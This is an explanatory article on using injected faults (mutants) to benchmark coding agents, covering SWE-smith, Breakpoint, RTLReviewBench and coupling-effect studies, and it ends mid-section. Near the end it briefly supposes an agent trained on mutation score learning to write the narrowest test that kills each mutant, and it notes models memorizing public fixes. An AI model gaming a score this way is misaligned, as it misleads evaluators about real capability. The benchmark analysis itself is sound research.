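# Injected faults as a measure of how well coding agents repair and review code

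## What injected faults are and what a fair measure requires

Fault injection means deliberately breaking working software to see whether a person or tool notices or repairs the damage. Software engineers have long used it to judge test suites, because a suite that misses many injected faults probably misses real ones too. More recently, researchers have used it to test coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they submit a result. The agent gets a broken program to repair or a piece of code to judge, and its score is the share it gets right. The score matters mainly because people use it to predict how well the agent will handle real faults.

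### Faults, failures and oracles

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech often lumps together as "bugs". A failure is an event in which the system delivers incorrect service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. In software, the fault is the defect in the code, and the failure is the wrong behaviour someone can observe when the code runs.

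Take an invented booking site whose customers may cancel free of charge if at least 14 days remain:

```python
def can_cancel(booking, today):
    """True if at least 14 days remain before the start."""
    return (booking.start - today).days >= 14
```

Testing researchers call a copy of a program with one small rule-based change a mutant, and they call the rule a mutation operator. For example, the operator "replace one comparison with another" could change `>=` to `>` in a booking site's cancellation check, so that customers must cancel more than 14 days ahead instead of at least 14. The program still runs and gives the right answer for almost every booking, but it wrongly refuses cancellations made exactly 14 days ahead. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines a test suite's mutation score as the percentage of mutants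 that the suite can distinguish from the original program.

Suppose the same site has a second fault, which nobody injected. The file that stores bookings, `storage.py`, converts every start time to UTC and discards the venue's time zone. The file with the cancellation rule, `rules.py`, also works out today's date in UTC. This does little harm in London. But Auckland is 12 hours ahead of UTC in June, so an event at 9 a.m. on 20 June is stored as 19 June. A customer who cancels on the afternoon of 6 June has 14 days left in Auckland time, but the site counts 13 and rejects the cancellation. The repair has to change both files so that `storage.py` keeps the venue's time zone and `rules.py` counts the days in it.

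Both customers run into the same failure, caused in the first case by a single character and in the second by two pieces of code that each look reasonable on their own. The mutant is an injected fault, which someone puts into working software for a test or for training. The Auckland fault is a real fault, which a person or a model introduced unintentionally while developing the software.

Deciding whether code is correct requires a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. For coding agents, the oracle is usually a test suite, but sometimes a simulation or a formal proof. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Test suites are often unsound. If the booking site's tests try 10 days and 20 days but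 never 14, the suite accepts the mutant. It also accepts the Auckland fault unless it includes a test for a venue far from London.

### Six ways to break a program

The table applies each method to the booking site. All the code is invented.

| Method | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mutant | A script applies a fixed rule to the code. | `>= 14` becomes `> 14` |
| Hand-seeded fault | An engineer types in a plausible slip. | `booking.start` becomes `booking.end` |
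| Model told to insert a bug | A language model gets the function and an order to break it subtly. | `(booking.start - today).days` becomes `abs((booking.start - today).days)`, so customers can cancel events long past |
| Model rewriting a function | A model sees only the function's name and description, writes the body afresh and may get it wrong. | `return today + timedelta(days=14) < booking.start` |
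| Regression left by adding a feature | An agent adds something new and breaks something old. | `notice = 7 if booking.user.is_member else 14` crashes for guests, who have no user record |
| Real fix reversed | The evaluator takes a developer's past repair and undoes it. | `today_in(booking.zone)` goes back to `today_utc()` |

The faults in the first three rows are made deliberately. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline that turns Python projects into training tasks for agents, uses both deliberate and accidental model-written faults. The prompt that asks for a bug includes hints, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, so a fault from a large language model can be identical to a mutant. The other prompt asks the model to rewrite a function and doesn't mention bugs, so the faults are mistakes the model sometimes makes while attempting a correct rewrite.

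In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent to invent and build a new feature without breaking anything that already worked, and kept the result whenever existing tests failed. The agent introduces these faults by accident, but they still count as injected because the researchers requested the feature in order to obtain them. They differ little from the real faults an agent introduces at work.

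Faults made by reversing a fix are also close to the boundary between injected and real faults. If the code around the fix has not changed, undoing the fix restores the original real fault, which is how Just and colleagues obtained their real faults. In SWE-smith, most reversals failed to apply because the surrounding code had changed, so a model had to write the old behaviour into the current version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained a model on reversed fixes, and the model then wrote new faults into unrelated code.

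### How one benchmark item comes about

The SWE-smith procedure, applied to the booking mutant, goes as follows.

1. The evaluator installs the project in a container, a sealed copy of its working environment, runs the test suite and notes which tests pass. Yang and colleagues checked that more than 80% did.
2. A script changes `>=` to `>` and saves the change as a patch.
3. The evaluator runs the suite again and keeps the patch only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
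4. A language model receives the patch, the source of one failing test and the output of the test run. It writes a report in the style of a user's complaint: customers cannot cancel exactly 14 days ahead.
5. The agent receives the broken project and the report, and edits the code. The evaluator runs the tests once more. The item counts as resolved if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. The share of items that an agent resolves is its resolve rate.

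In SWE-smith, step 3 kept 56% of the bugs that a model was asked to write, 40% of the rule-based changes and 35% of the rewritten functions. The rest broke no test, either because the tests did not cover the change or because the new code worked correctly. Every fault that remains is therefore one that the project's existing tests detect. The Auckland fault, by contrast, reached customers because the existing tests passed with the fault in place. A developer who fixes such a fault usually adds or strengthens a test. Just and colleagues found exactly one test that exposed the fault for 80% of their real faults, whereas the median SWE-smith fault breaks six tests. An agent working on a SWE-smith item can also run the failing tests itself, because the pipeline creates no hidden ones.

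*Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the same family, defines the procedure formally. A repository is a triple R = (F, T, G), where F is the set of functions, T is the set of tests, each returning 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and G records which function calls which. The evaluator replaces a function f in F with a corrupted version f′, and the agent has to supply a third version, f″. The agent scores 1 if every test in T passes on the repository with f″ in it, and 0 otherwise. This definition does not require f″ to behave like f on inputs that the tests leave out, and Hariharan and colleagues call the passing tests a proxy for restored function.

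How much to tell the agent at the start is a separate decision. Breakpoint names the function when it has deleted the function's body, but when a model has corrupted the function, the agent gets only the failing tests and has to find the fault. Naming the function would make the booking mutant nearly trivial to repair.

### Repair and oversight

In a repair task, the agent knows that something is wrong and has to fix it. Oversight includes reviewing code that may have no faults and deciding whether it does. It also includes diagnosis, where the agent has to identify why a system failed but doesn't necessarily have to fix it.

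*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is a clean version of the review task, built from 114 small hardware designs written in Verilog. Each design has one module that passes its simulation and one that fails. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the two modules, cannot run anything, and answers "correct" or "buggy" or abstains. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, since calling every module buggy gives a catch rate of 100%. Repair benchmarks have no equivalent of a false alarm because every item is broken. Of the 114 faulty modules in *RTLReviewBench*, engineers seeded 17 by hand. The other 97 are language models' failed attempts to write the design, so their faults are real in the sense used above.

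Reviewers of ordinary software mostly look at changes, so a test of review, unlike a test of repair, needs a change that introduces the fault. The easiest way to get one is to reverse a later fix. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that most benchmarks for security review do this. For the Auckland fault, the reversed fix would be a short patch that deletes the time-zone handling from two files, which looks suspicious at a glance. The change that actually caused the fault was probably the large one that created the booking database and left out the time zone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 review tasks that instead use the original changes behind bugs that people later confirmed and fixed.

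### Why evaluators inject

Real faults are hard to obtain in usable form. Just and colleagues searched the histories of five Java programs and found 1,179 revisions that looked like bug fixes. After minor repairs, 836 pairs of faulty and fixed versions compiled, and the researchers could reproduce the fault with a test in 437 of them. Developers often mix a fix with new features and tidying, so the researchers then read every fix by hand and ended with 357 isolated faults. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) report in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* that SWE-bench, the best-known collection of real repair tasks for agents, kept only 2,294 of about 90,000 proposed code changes. Chen and colleagues point out that new real tasks arrive only as fast as people develop software.

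Faults can be injected in large numbers. The SWE-smith pipeline of Yang and colleagues produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one researcher's time, though the money covered written problem reports for only 10,000 of them. The evaluator also knows a solution in advance, because undoing the patch that injected the fault fixes it. Knowing the faults is even more useful for oversight, because an evaluator can't count the faults a reviewer missed without a full list of them, and nobody has such a list for ordinary code.

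Injecting faults also lets researchers adjust the difficulty. Hariharan and colleagues could make tasks harder by choosing longer functions or ones that more of the program depends on, or by corrupting several related functions at once. Models from early 2025 solved up to 55% of the easier tasks and none of the tasks with four simultaneous corruptions.

The last attraction of injected faults is that they are new. Real faults in public projects have public fixes, and Jiang and colleagues describe two ways in which these spoil a benchmark. An agent with access to the internet or the project's later history can look up the fix, which an isolated environment prevents. The fix can also enter the training data of newer models, which isolation can't prevent. A fault injected last week has no published fix, but the original code that would repair it is already public. Yang and colleagues drew on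 the most downloaded Python packages and dropped any with fewer than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and code that popular is likely to be in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the `>= 14` in the original line can restore it without working anything out.

### Level, ranking and improvement

A score on injected faults can support three claims about real ones. The level claim is that the agent will succeed at the same rate on real faults as on injected ones. The ranking claim is that the agent that does better on injected faults also does better on real ones. The improvement claim is that improving an agent on injected faults also improves it on real ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two agents each attempt 100 injected and 100 real faults, and agent B's developers then train it further on injected faults.

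| | Injected faults resolved | Real faults resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 45 |
| Agent B | 60 | 30 |
| Agent B after more training | 75 | 30 |

Agent A leads in both columns, so injected faults rank the agents correctly. But they overstate how well A repairs real faults, since a company that expected it to fix four in five would see it fix fewer than half. Injected faults also overstate B's improvement, because B gained 15 points on them and none on real faults. The ranking doesn't show this, as A is still ahead in both columns.

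Researchers have often settled for ranking test suites or models rather than interpreting their absolute scores. Just and colleagues left in mutants that behave exactly like the original program. No test can detect these mutants, so they lower every mutation score. This was acceptable because the study compared suites on the same set of mutants and did not interpret the absolute scores. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that resolve rates on agent benchmarks that differ in language and difficulty do not support strict absolute comparison, but that the order of the models is still a useful reference.

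The three claims require different things of a benchmark. The level carries over only if the benchmark matches ordinary development in nearly every respect, including the mix of easy and hard faults, how much the problem report reveals, how reliably the oracle rejects a bad patch and, for a reviewer, how much of the code is correct. The ranking can carry over despite a mismatch, as long as the mismatch affects all agents about equally. It doesn't if agent B is unusually quick to spot one odd character while agent A is better at following a value through several files, because B will then score higher on a benchmark full of mutants like `> 14` and A will do better on a month of faults like the Auckland one. Whether improvement carries over depends on what the agent has learned. Training it to check every comparison sign will raise its score on mutants but won't help it fix the fault that keeps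 the Auckland customer from cancelling.

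## The coupling effect: whether tests that catch simple faults catch real ones

Most injected faults are small changes in one place, like `> 14` in the booking site, but many real faults are larger or spread across several places. The usual argument for using small faults to represent the rest, taken from research on software testing, is that a test suite sensitive enough to catch the small faults will also catch most of the larger ones.

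### Two assumptions from 1978

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors in a program are often also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect and offered it as a way to save work, since a script can list a program's simple faults but nobody can list every fault it might have. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace a companion assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, to the same paper. It holds that programmers tend to write programs that are close to correct, so a few small changes would fix any faults.

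*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) formalizes both assumptions. Let f be the specified function, P the program somebody wrote, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f. The mutants are a small subset of Φ, and D is a set of test inputs. D separates P from another program if the two give different outputs on at least one input in D. The coupling effect is that if D separates P from every mutant that behaves differently from P, it also separates P from every program in Φ that behaves differently from P.

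Together, the assumptions would let a finite set of tests D prove a program P correct. Suppose P gives the right output on all of D, and D separates P from its mutants. By the coupling effect, D then also separates P from every program in Φ that behaves differently. If P were wrong, some program Q in Φ would be right, and Q would agree with P on all of D. Q would then have to behave exactly like P, so P cannot be wrong.

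Whether the coupling effect holds depends on the kind of program. Budd and colleagues proved it for decision tables, programs whose rules match patterns of yes-or-no conditions and trigger actions. A table with n conditions has 2ⁿ possible inputs, but two tests for each entry in the table are enough. The proof requires that no two rules trigger the same set of actions. Without this restriction, the effect can fail. Budd and colleagues found a table with four conditions for which eight inputs kill every mutant but don't distinguish the table from another one that treats a ninth input differently.

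The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to test, because the result depends on what counts as close to a correct program. The `> 14` mutant is one character away from the correct program. The repair for the Auckland fault touches two files, and whether the faulty site counts as close to the correct one depends on how broadly "close" is defined. *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis* tries to measure the distance by rebuilding 835 real Java faults through chains of mutations, where a longer chain means a program further from correct. It describes earlier research on the hypothesis as contradictory. One can test the coupling effect without deciding what counts as close, since it concerns which tests a fault breaks rather than how the fault looks in the code.

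### When simple faults combine

The first experiments built complex faults out of simple ones. Jia and Harman report that Lipton and Sayward sampled mutants with two, three and four changes in a small program called FIND, and that tests good enough for the single-change mutants were also good enough for the combinations. In 1992, Offutt extended the experiment to two more programs and to every pair of changes. Tests that killed the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes.

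Offutt was careful about what this supports. He distinguished the mutation coupling effect, which concerns combinations of mutants, from the general claim about complex faults of any kind, and his experiment tested only the former. Even for combinations, coupling can fail, because one fault can hide another. Suppose the booking site has a fault that adds two days to the count, and also has `>` where it should have `>=`:

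| Days left | Correct answer | Two days added | `>` for `>=` | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |
| 13 | refuse | allow | refuse | allow |
| 14 | allow | allow | refuse | allow |

A suite that tries 12 and 14 days catches each fault on its own and misses the two together. A suite that tries 13 and 14 catches all three programs. (Confusingly, Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) use "fault coupling" for exactly this kind of miss, so in their vocabulary coupling is bad news.)

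In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce calculate how often one fault should hide another. Suppose a program runs a part g, then passes the result to a part h, which produces the output, and each part has one fault. If a test input catches the fault in g when it occurs alone, the faulty g passes h a wrong value on that input. The fault in h hides this only if the faulty h turns the wrong value into the right output. If h accepts m different values and can produce n different outputs, nᵐ functions could take its place, and nᵐ⁻¹ of them give the right output for that value. The chance of hiding is therefore nᵐ⁻¹/nᵐ, or 1/n, so the test still catches the pair with probability 1 − 1/n.

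1/n is tiny for a function that returns a price, but it is one half for `can_cancel`, which returns only true or false. The reassurance is therefore weakest where the last step is a yes-or-no decision. The calculation also treats every possible faulty h as equally likely, which is unrealistic: a slip in a sorting routine doesn't turn it into a shuffling routine. Gopinath and colleagues argue that the result still holds when only textually similar replacements are possible, and their measurements support this. Across 25 real projects, they found that tests that catch a fault alone also catch it in combination with others at a rate above 99%.

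All of this applies only to faults that can be separated into two parts. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a function that swaps two values with `x, y = y, x`. Changing the right-hand side to `x, y` takes two edits, but the result can't be divided into two faulty steps, so they treat it as a new fault that the theory doesn't cover. The Auckland fault is more like the broken swap than the cases in the table above. The two files have to agree on a time zone, and correcting only one leaves the site wrong for some customers. High coupling among combined mutants therefore does little to predict whether tests for mutants would catch this fault.

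### One test more

Just and colleagues studied coupling in 357 isolated real faults, from programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They consider a complex fault coupled to a group of simple ones when any test that catches the whole group also catches the complex fault. For these faults, they generated about 230,000 mutants using four common families of operator: replacing constants, replacing operators, modifying branch conditions and deleting statements.

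For each real fault they built two test suites that differ by a single test:

1. The weaker suite passes on both the faulty and the repaired version, so it misses the fault.
2. The stronger suite contains one added or improved test, taken from the developers' own repair, which fails on the faulty version.
3. A tool mutates the classes that the repair changed, starting from the repaired code, and counts the mutants that each suite kills.
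4. If the stronger suite kills at least one mutant that the weaker suite misses, the fault counts as coupled.

The 357 faults gave 480 such pairs, because some repairs came with several tests.

Suppose the weaker suite for the booking site tests London bookings with 10 and 20 days left. The stronger suite adds the Auckland customer, who has exactly 14 days left and should be allowed to cancel. The `> 14` mutant of the repaired program doesn't let that customer cancel, so the new test kills a mutant that the London tests missed. By the rule in step 4, the Auckland fault is coupled to `> 14`.

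This result is slightly odd, because a developer who set out to kill `> 14` would most likely write a test for a London booking with 14 days left, which would kill the mutant but miss the Auckland fault. Under the definition, tests that catch the mutants also catch the real fault. The experiment works in the other direction, starting with a test known to catch the real fault and identifying which mutants it also kills. Within the developers' suite the two are nearly equivalent, since only the new test kills those mutants, but with other tests they can differ.

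There is a second complication. A new test may run code that no earlier test reached, and it will then kill mutants there whether or not it checks anything subtle. Just and colleagues therefore separated the pairs by whether the extra test ran any new statements:

| Extra test | Pairs | Pairs with a newly killed mutant | New mutants killed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no new statements | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |
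| Ran new statements | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |

Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant, but the coupling was often weak. The table shows that when the extra test reached no new code, it killed no additional mutant in about 40% of cases and only one to three in another 45%. The mutants it did kill came disproportionately from three operators, which replace a comparison, replace a logical connective or delete a statement. A benchmark builder who can't use every operator has some reason to start with those, although Just and colleagues chose them for what they reveal about tests, not for how hard their mutants are to repair.

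### The faults that no mutant stands for

Just and colleagues read through the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. For 25, a stronger version of an existing operator would have produced a coupled mutant, and 7 needed a new operator. For the remaining 63, or about one real fault in six, they could find no obvious operator that would do. Here is one fault from each group, with the faulty line above the repaired one:

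```java
// Closure Compiler: needs a stronger operator
int indexOfDot = namespace.indexOf('.');
int indexOfDot = namespace.lastIndexOf('.');

// Commons Math: needs a new operator (only the exponent of a power is shown)
-dim / 2
-0.5 * dim

// Commons Math: no obvious operator
if (u * v == 0)
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))
```

In the Closure fault, the program looks for the first dot in a name when it needs the last. Replacing every method call with every alternative would produce too many mutants, so tools rarely do it, but Just and colleagues suggest swapping library methods that do related things. The middle fault comes from integer division. If `dim` is 3, Java computes the exponent as −1 instead of −1.5. A mutation operator that replaces 2.0 with 2 would create faults of this kind.

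The last fault, the most awkward one, is checking whether a product is zero to find out whether either factor is. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 times 65,536 overflows to exactly 0, so the condition is true even though neither factor is zero. Ordinary mutants of that line, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, fail on everyday inputs, so killing them doesn't require anyone to think of overflow.

Most of the 63 were more ordinary. In 37 cases, the developers had to rewrite or modify a wrong algorithm. Another 7 came from code that should not have been there, and 5 from calls to the wrong one of two similar methods inside the program. No mutation operator reproduces a failure to account for time zones, so the Auckland fault would belong with these faults if the suite already had a London test at 14 days, at least if the mutants were made from the code before the repair.

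### Google, more Java and deep learning

The closest thing to an independent check is *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), which studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google developers had recently fixed in C++, Java, Python and Go. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines the fixes touched and found a coupled mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%.

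Petrović and colleagues require the mutant to exist in the faulty code as well as in the repaired code, which is stricter than the rule Just and colleagues used. Just and colleagues mutated the repaired program, so a mutant that deletes part of the repair could count, although no tool could have produced it while the fault was live. Petrović and colleagues needed to exclude such mutants because they wanted to know whether a mutation tool would have warned developers when they introduced the bug. Even so, 70% of bugs meet the stricter rule, which makes the earlier figure more believable.

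Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 uncoupled Google bugs and found familiar reasons for the lack of coupling: 14 needed a stronger mutation operator, 13 needed a new one, and 23 had no obvious operator. The last group included configuration changes and mistakes in higher-level specifications. The researchers conclude that mutation helps test whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

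In *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults with Defects4J 2.0*, Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022) studied 337 Java faults from 15 projects using two mutation tools, and found at least one coupled mutant for 80.7% of the faults. The study covers a wider range of programs, but its sample is not independent, because Defects4J grew out of the collection that Just and colleagues built. Using a second tool also makes it more likely that each fault has a coupled mutant. Surprisingly, the uncoupled faults usually had small fixes, and even a one-line fault like `indexOf` can have no mutant that behaves like it.

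Laurent and colleagues also found that, for every operator they used, fewer than 4% of the mutants were coupled to the real fault under study. So even though most real faults have a coupled mutant, it doesn't follow that most mutants represent a real fault, which is what someone who builds a benchmark from randomly drawn mutants needs to be true. The 4% figure understates how many do, since a mutant that isn't coupled to the recorded fault may resemble one that nobody recorded. But the coupling results don't support the assumption that an arbitrary mutant is a good stand-in for a real fault.

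A stricter definition of coupling also lowers the share of faults that have a coupled mutant. In 2023, Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, compared 144 of the Java faults with 32,002 mutants from 31 operators. They mutated only the lines that the developers' fixes had changed, which gives the mutants a good chance of resembling the fault. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, and for the same reason, such as the same exception or broken assertion. Only 9.9% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 74 of the faults (51%) had at least one such mutant. The study left out faults whose changed lines yielded no usable mutants, so the share among all real faults is probably lower.

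Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, asked the same question about programs that train neural networks. A fault there may sit in the training data or the training script and show up only as a worse model. Training is partly random, so a test input may expose the fault after one training run and not after the next. Ahmed and colleagues trained each version five times and recorded, for each input t, the share of runs in which the correct model classified it properly and the faulty one did not. Call this share M(t) for a mutant and F(t) for the real fault. They then computed two numbers, summing over all test inputs:

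```text
coupling strength     = sum of min(M(t), F(t)) / sum of M(t)
behavioural similarity = sum of min(M(t), F(t)) / sum of max(M(t), F(t))
```

Suppose 10 inputs reliably expose the mutant, 30 reliably expose the real fault, and 6 expose both. Coupling strength is 6/10, the share of inputs exposing the mutant that also expose the real fault. Similarity is only 6/34, because 34 inputs expose at least one of the two and 28 of those expose only one. These invented numbers give values close to those Ahmed and colleagues found for 86 real faults. When they injected the mutation before training, into the data or the script, most operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5 and a median similarity between about 0.15 and 0.25. Mutations made directly to a finished model scored lower on both measures, which suggests it helps to inject a fault at the stage where people make mistakes.

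Coupling strength measures whether tests that catch the mutant also catch the real fault, which is the direction the original definition requires. The gap between the two numbers is also a reason not to infer from coupling that two faults behave alike. Tests that catch one fault can be quite good at catching another even when the two faults behave differently on most of the inputs that matter.

### From test suites to agents

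Someone who wants to use these results to defend a repair benchmark has to get from tests to agents. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Tests that catch simple faults catch most real ones.
2. So a real fault and the mutants coupled to it look alike from outside, because they make the same tests fail.
3. An agent that can repair one of two faults that look alike from outside can usually repair the other.
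4. So success at repairing mutants indicates success at repairing real faults.

Decent evidence supports the claim that tests which catch simple faults also catch real ones. In the Java and Google studies, between 70% and 81% of real faults had a coupled mutant, though most of the evidence comes from tests already known to catch the real fault. The faults also date from before coding agents became common, and the competent programmer hypothesis was about people, so code written by a language model may not go wrong in the same proportions.

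It is less certain that injected faults resemble real ones. Gay and Salahirad found a mutant that failed the same tests for the same reasons for only half of the faults they studied, and one mutant in ten matched a fault this closely. Benchmark faults chosen without regard to coupling will often differ from real faults even in their test results, as the median SWE-smith fault does by breaking six tests.

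The main problem is inferring that similar-looking faults are equally repairable. Coupling relates tests to faults and describes whether a test suite will detect them. A repair agent usually starts after detection, with a failing test or a report, and still has to find the cause. The definition of coupling doesn't cover where the cause is or how much code a repair has to change.

On the booking site, the `> 14` mutant and the Auckland fault fail the same test but differ greatly in how hard they are to repair. In the suite with two London tests and the Auckland test, each makes only the Auckland test fail, at the same assertion, because the site refuses a customer it should have allowed. By test results alone, the mutant meets Gay and Salahirad's standard for strong coupling. Yet an agent repairs the mutant by adding one character to the line that the test exercises, while to repair the Auckland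 fault it must work out that a different file discarded the time zone weeks before the customer clicked "cancel". Just and colleagues, whose results are usually cited to justify using mutants, themselves call it unclear whether methods for locating and repairing faults that do well on mutants do equally well on real faults.

Coupling bears much more directly on agents that write tests, because they produce test suites, which are what the studies measured. If an agent's tests kill many mutants, they would probably catch many real faults too. But the agent might learn to write the narrowest test that kills each mutant, like the London booking with 14 days left. Petrović and colleagues have some evidence that people don't do this. The more often Google's developers had seen mutants in a file, the fewer of the later mutants in that file survived its tests (a rank correlation of −0.50), so the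 tests they added caught more than the mutants that prompted them. An agent trained to maximize its mutation score has a stronger incentive to write narrow tests than a developer whose colleagues review the tests.

Whether coupling applies to a reviewer depends on how it works. It applies to a reviewer that writes and runs new tests for a change, as it does to a test writer, because both catch faults through tests. Running only the project's existing tests won't reveal a fault like Auckland's, which reached customers because those tests passed. Coupling doesn't apply to a reviewer that reads the code without running it, as in RTLReviewBench. Such a reviewer may spot `> 14` by comparing the line with the sentence "at least 14 days" and still have no reason to suspect the time zone, regardless of how the two faults affect a test suite.

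The best defence of repair benchmarks is that faults that behave alike may take similar skill to repair. Much of debugging is tracing a symptom back through the program. When two faults break the same test in the same way, the agent starts from the same symptom and often traces it through the same functions. If agents usually fail at tracing, an agent that succeeds at it for the mutant should often succeed for the real fault. Even in the booking example, the first half of the search is the same, because both repairs begin by following the Auckland test into `rules.py`.

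This is plausible and testable. For each real fault, an experimenter would need a strongly coupled mutant in the same program, with the same failing test and an equally informative problem report. As a control, the experimenter would add an uncoupled mutant from the same lines, with a repair of about the same size. Agents would attempt all three. If faults that behave alike take the same skill to handle, success on the coupled mutant should predict success on the real fault better than success on the control does. Equal success rates on the coupled mutants and the real faults would support the level claim, and agents ranking in the same order on both would support the ranking claim. To test the improvement claim, the experimenter would have to train one copy of an agent on coupled mutants and another on uncoupled ones, and see whether the first improves more on real faults.

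Gay and Salahirad's 74 faults with strongly coupled mutants would be a natural starting point for a study of coding agents, though the fixes have been public for years and a model may have memorized them. Even a clear positive result would apply only to faults that have coupled mutants. Faults such as a wrong algorithm or a forgotten time zone often have none, so a benchmark made of mutants would contain nothing that corresponds to them.

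## Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

A tester choosing between two test suites doesn't know which real faults the program contains, but can count the mutants each suite kills. The coupling results suggest that the suite with the higher mutation score should find more real faults too. Researchers check this on programs whose real faults they know. They collect many test suites for each program, record each suite's mutation score and whether it detects a given real fault, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that detection rises exactly in line with mutation score, and 0 means that suites with high mutation scores do no better on average.

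A high correlation doesn't have to mean that mutants resemble real faults, because a third factor can raise both numbers. The obvious candidate is the number of tests in a suite. Suppose a researcher draws 200 random suites for the booking site from a large pool of tests, with these invented results:

| Tests in the suite | Mutation score | Suites | Suites that find the real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
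| 10 | 40% | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 90% | 50 | 40 |

Over all 200 suites, the correlation between mutation score and finding the fault is 0.58. Among suites of the same size it is zero, since those that kill 50% of the mutants find the fault no more often than those that kill 40%. Suite size is a confounder here, because mutation score predicts finding the fault only through larger suites doing better on both.

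### Thirty-eight faults in one C program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, avoided this problem by giving every suite the same number of tests. They mainly studied Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency with 38 real faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each. The median suite killed 75% of the mutants and detected 76% of the real faults.

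They repeated the exercise on seven much smaller programs, in which ten people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them realistic. The suites detected a smaller share of the planted faults than of the mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points, because the planted faults were hard to find. A single test from the pool had a 14% chance of detecting the average real fault in Space, but only a 3.5% chance of detecting the average planted one. This is partly because the people who assembled the planted faults had thrown out about 38% of the original proposals for being too easy to detect.

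In the Space result, the average test suite did equally well on mutants and real faults. This supports a claim about level, but it doesn't establish a ranking, because the two averages can match even if the suites that kill the most mutants are no better than the others at finding real faults.

Even the level of the detection rate turned out to depend on the choice of mutants. In *The Use of Mutation in Testing Experiments and Its Sensitivity to External Threats*, Namin and Kakarla (2011) reused the same C programs and tests with a different mutation tool, which had 108 operators, while Andrews and colleagues had used four classes of operators. This time the mutants in Space tended to be harder to detect than the real faults. Just and colleagues summarize the result as a weak correlation between the two detection rates. Namin and Kakarla also tested small Java programs, where hand-seeded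 faults were easier to detect than mutants. Both studies had found hand-seeded faults harder to detect than mutants in C, but the tests for most of the Java programs killed fewer than 30% of the mutants and may have been too weak to show much. Namin and Kakarla warn that conclusions from mutants are sensitive to the operators, the size of the test suites and the programming language.

### Generated suites for 194 Java faults

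Just and colleagues' coupling experiment compared pairs of developer-written test suites. To correlate mutation scores with fault detection, they needed many suites per fault, some that detected it and some that missed it, so they used three automatic test-generation tools for the second half of the study. The tools produced 35,141 usable suites, and 194 of the real faults were detected by at least one suite and missed by at least one other.

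The paper plots the correlation coefficients for each program and describes them as "positive, usually strong or moderate". For real faults without a coupled mutant, the correlation was negligible or even negative. This suggests that suite size doesn't explain the whole correlation, because larger suites should then have been better at finding the uncoupled faults too. The evidence is not decisive, since uncoupled faults may be so hard to trigger that extra tests of the usual kind make no difference.

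As in the coupling experiment, Just and colleagues controlled for another possible confounder, code coverage, which is the share of the program that a suite runs. They compared pairs of suites, one that detected the fault and one that missed it, and counted only the mutants in code that both suites ran. They then estimated how often the suite that detected the fault also had the higher mutation score, which would be half the time if the two were unrelated. The average for each program ranged from 66% for the Closure compiler to 81% for the date library Joda-Time, and the difference was statistically significant for 182 of the 194 faults. They did not hold the number of tests fixed in this comparison.

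### Holding suite size fixed

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did hold suite size fixed in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*. They used 231 of the same Java faults and added 68 real faults from four C programs, including the Unix tools grep and make. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of random size, then another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool.

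When test suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75, which agrees with the earlier Java result. They fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when the researchers compared suites of equal size. The drop was similar in C and Java, and it also occurred when the researchers used only the developers' tests. Suite size therefore explained much of the original correlation.

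Papadakis and colleagues blame the weakness of what remains on irrelevant mutants. They measured how closely each mutant's behaviour matched the real fault's with a coefficient borrowed from research on locating faults:

```text
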